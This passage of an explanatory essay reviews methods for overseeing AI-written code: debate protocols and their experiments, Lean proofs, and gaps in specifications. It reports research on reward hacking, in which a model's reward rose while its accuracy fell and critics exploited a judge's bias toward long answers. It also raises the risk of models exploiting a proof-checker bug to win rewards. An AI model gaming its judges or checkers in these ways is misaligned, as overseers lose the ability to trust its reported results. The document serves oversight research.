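- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can keep her average reward low unless her answers are usually correct.
- **Completeness.** An honest Alice can earn at least a certain reward against any Bob, however powerful. This holds if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is *stable*.

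Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works, when two thirds of them do. For an argument in which all 1,000 steps must be right, ρ is 1,000, so a doubt of 0.1 percent about each step can undermine the conclusion.

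This is a problem for code because "This program has no bugs" is true only if every part is correct, which makes the most natural argument for it very unstable. Bob can give each of 1,000 correct steps a 99.9 percent chance of being right and still reject the whole argument, just as he rejected the faulty one. The protocol errs on the side of safety by rejecting both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice provide enough tests for the evidence to remain convincing even if any one test is doubtful. She then needs overlapping evidence for the same parts of the code, not just more separate claims.

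Stability also determines how many debates training requires. With d rounds, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. For three rounds, that is about 64 if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10. Bob's extra computation also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts into which Alice splits a claim. That factor is 512 for three parts but about a billion for ten, so the result is practical only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts.

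The theorem describes averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any particular program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice learns to answer almost all questions correctly if her arguments nearly always meet the conditions and training reaches the right kind of equilibrium. They also assume that the person judges the final small claim correctly, and they list systematic human errors as an unsolved problem.

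The 2025 version of the paper used the wrong kind of probability to define stability in this theorem. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they are listed as authors on the corrected version from July 2026.

### What debate experiments have found

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on code. A strong model solved programming-contest problems or logic puzzles and argued for its solution. A critic, running on the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a version without the critic. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which is out of 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

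| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Where debate helped, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before, which is the more useful kind of improvement for training.

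Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. Judges also checked less when they had a critic, which resembles over-reliance in people. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had verified the solution 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one. The study tested only five pairs, so the rule about when debate helps is still a hypothesis.

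The critic's first statement produced the whole gain, and the extra rounds added nothing measurable. The benefit therefore came from having an independent reviewer rather than from narrowing the dispute to one small claim. However, the experiment used contest problems, which are short enough for the judge to read in full. In theory, narrowing the dispute should help most on codebases too large for the judge to read, which the experiment didn't include.

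Debate seems more promising as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems using rewards from a weaker, unchanging AI judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the correct answers determined the reward.

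This worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs, the critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long responses. A limit of up to 150 words solved this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can prevent the critic from explaining itself clearly. That could seriously handicap a critic trying to explain a bug that depends on several distant pieces of code. One model also played both roles, so a flaw it can't recognise would probably escape the critic too.

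People can also judge more accurately after hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

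Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Current models usually tell the truth, so a judge who believed everything would score well without overseeing anything. They instead compare how much a model gains by arguing for the true answer with how much it gains by arguing for a false one. Debate did best by this measure in a small test on school maths with older models.

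Accuracy also doesn't show whether the judge rejected a solution for the right reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues note that researchers studying debate and similar methods have mostly ignored this question.

### Tests and proofs

A test shows that a program works on a particular input. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) studied fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for 500 real software issues. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still failed on some other input.

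A proof about a program can cover every input the program could receive. It begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Someone then proves that the program meets the specification, writing the proof in a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean is one such language, and it can express both programs and proofs. An AI system can write the proof, and people who trust the checker don't have to read it, however long it is.

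A proof that no input makes a program violate its specification can be checked, whereas a report that lists no bugs gives a reviewer nothing to check for that claim. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one. However, the proof covers only what the specification states.

### A bank that loses everyone's money

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, use a small banking program to illustrate their specifications. A ledger records which accounts exist and how much is in each. One of the requirements concerns opening an account:

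for every id and ledger: if exists(id, ledger) is false, then balance(id, create(id, ledger)) = 0

In words, a new account starts with a balance of zero. Here is a program that meets this requirement:

create(id, ledger) = a ledger containing only the account id, with a balance of 0

The proof is easy and covers every possible account and ledger, but the requirement doesn't mention other accounts. Suppose Ada has £500 in the bank and Ben opens an account. The program returns a ledger containing only Ben's account, so Ada's money is gone.

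A second requirement, that opening an account leaves all other balances unchanged, would rule out this program. Another bad program could still pass both requirements if its *exists* function always returned "true", so that the first requirement never applied, and its *create* function returned the ledger unchanged without opening an account. Ye and colleagues guard against such gaps by constraining each function with several requirements, but someone has to think of those requirements.

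Real specifications can have similar gaps. *lean-zip* is a file compression library that Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, wrote with Claude Code. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) presents its main theorem, that compressing any input under about a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted files, but a program that left its input unchanged in both directions would also satisfy the theorem, without making any file smaller. Ordinary tests help rule that out. Lean (2026), the project behind the language, describes a similar AI conversion of the compression library zlib, in which the converted code had a proof and also passed a test suite.

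### How far AI-written proofs have come

Morrison's library took about two months and 660 Claude Code sessions. AI has also become much better at proving things about programs that people have already specified. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 theorems in a collection called reglang. Earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight.

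Writing a whole verified codebase is harder. In *Vero*, Ye and colleagues gave agents 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 and proved nothing on the hardest ones. Agents tended to prove each requirement separately, without building the shared results that a large project needs. They sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The swap is sensible if the simpler algorithm is just as good, but a specification with no speed requirement would also allow a much slower one.

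A correct specification helps a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0 percent of the issues in SWE-Proof without a specification and 95.1 percent when Ma and colleagues supplied one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed the researchers' audit. That figure may be too high, because the researchers also report that 51 percent failed on resolved issues and 92 percent on unresolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate below half. Like the rule about new accounts, the faulty specifications typically covered part of the required behaviour and left the rest unconstrained.

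Developers can avoid writing a specification if they already have a working program. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents make existing programs faster and prove that each new version matches the original. Any bug in the preserved behaviour will carry over to the new version.

### Bugs outside the proof

A proof also relies on everything underneath the program. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. After 105 million runs, the author had found no memory errors in the verified code, but had found one in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Another part of the library, which no specification covered, had a flaw that could make it stop working.

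An AI-assisted search often turns up many bugs in older code, but both of the bugs here were outside what Morrison had proved. This is strong evidence that proofs work, and also a reason to keep testing verified software.

The proof checker can be wrong too. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, so people have to rely on the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem appear valid. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and was fixed in a later version. If developers rewarded a model for producing proofs that Lean accepts, the model could learn to exploit a bug like this. Several groups have written independent versions of Lean's core checker, and running a proof through more than one would help unless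 they share the same mistake.

### Checking the specification

Ma and colleagues used a series of checks to find faulty specifications before adding them to SWE-Proof. Some of these would also be useful to an ordinary software team:

- The correct program must pass, and the old version with the bug must fail.
- The researchers make small changes to the correct program, such as replacing one operator with another. If an altered program still passes, the specification may have a gap.
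- AI auditors try to write a wrong program that passes. The program that deletes Ada's account is what they would be looking for.
- Other auditors look for correct behaviour that the specification forbids.

Ye and colleagues added a check in which an agent that can't meet a specification may try to prove that no program could meet it, or that the reference program violates it. The check exposed several errors that had survived manual review.

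These checks are easiest when a correct program already exists, as it did for both benchmarks. A team writing new software has no such program to compare against. The search for a wrong program that passes is also a search for omissions, and it can miss some, so it too would have to be checked for completeness.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can formally guarantee that a specification matches what people meant. They also couldn't prove that the verified version of each fix behaves like the Python code that runs. Instead, they compared the two on at least 100,000 inputs per fix and had AI auditors look for differences, so part of the guarantee still depends on testing.

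### What a person still has to judge

All three methods could catch the bug that deletes Ada's account, but they would ask different things of the person in charge.

| Method | What the person judges | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for omissions | Should the plan include the effect on other customers? | Aspects that no agent suggests, and bugs that checkers miss in the listed aspects |
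| Debate | Did Ada's balance disappear in this example? | Flaws that the opposing model can't find, and arguments that mislead the judge |
| Machine-checked proof | Do these requirements describe how a bank should work? | Behaviour that the specification leaves out, and faults in the checker or the software underneath |

Debate gives the person the easiest question to answer, but the answer resolves only one dispute. A proof establishes far more, and a specification is often much shorter than the code it describes. But the person has to decide whether the specification includes every requirement, and both people and language models are bad at noticing what is missing from a list.

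The methods can also be used together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims, which are often unstable, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. For a codebase, one agent could propose requirements that the specification lacks, and two others could debate whether each one matters. A computer would then check that the program meets the requirements the person accepts. This would leave far fewer ways for an ordinary bug to go undetected. It would help much less with questions such as whether a design will be easy to change in two years, because nobody knows how to specify that.
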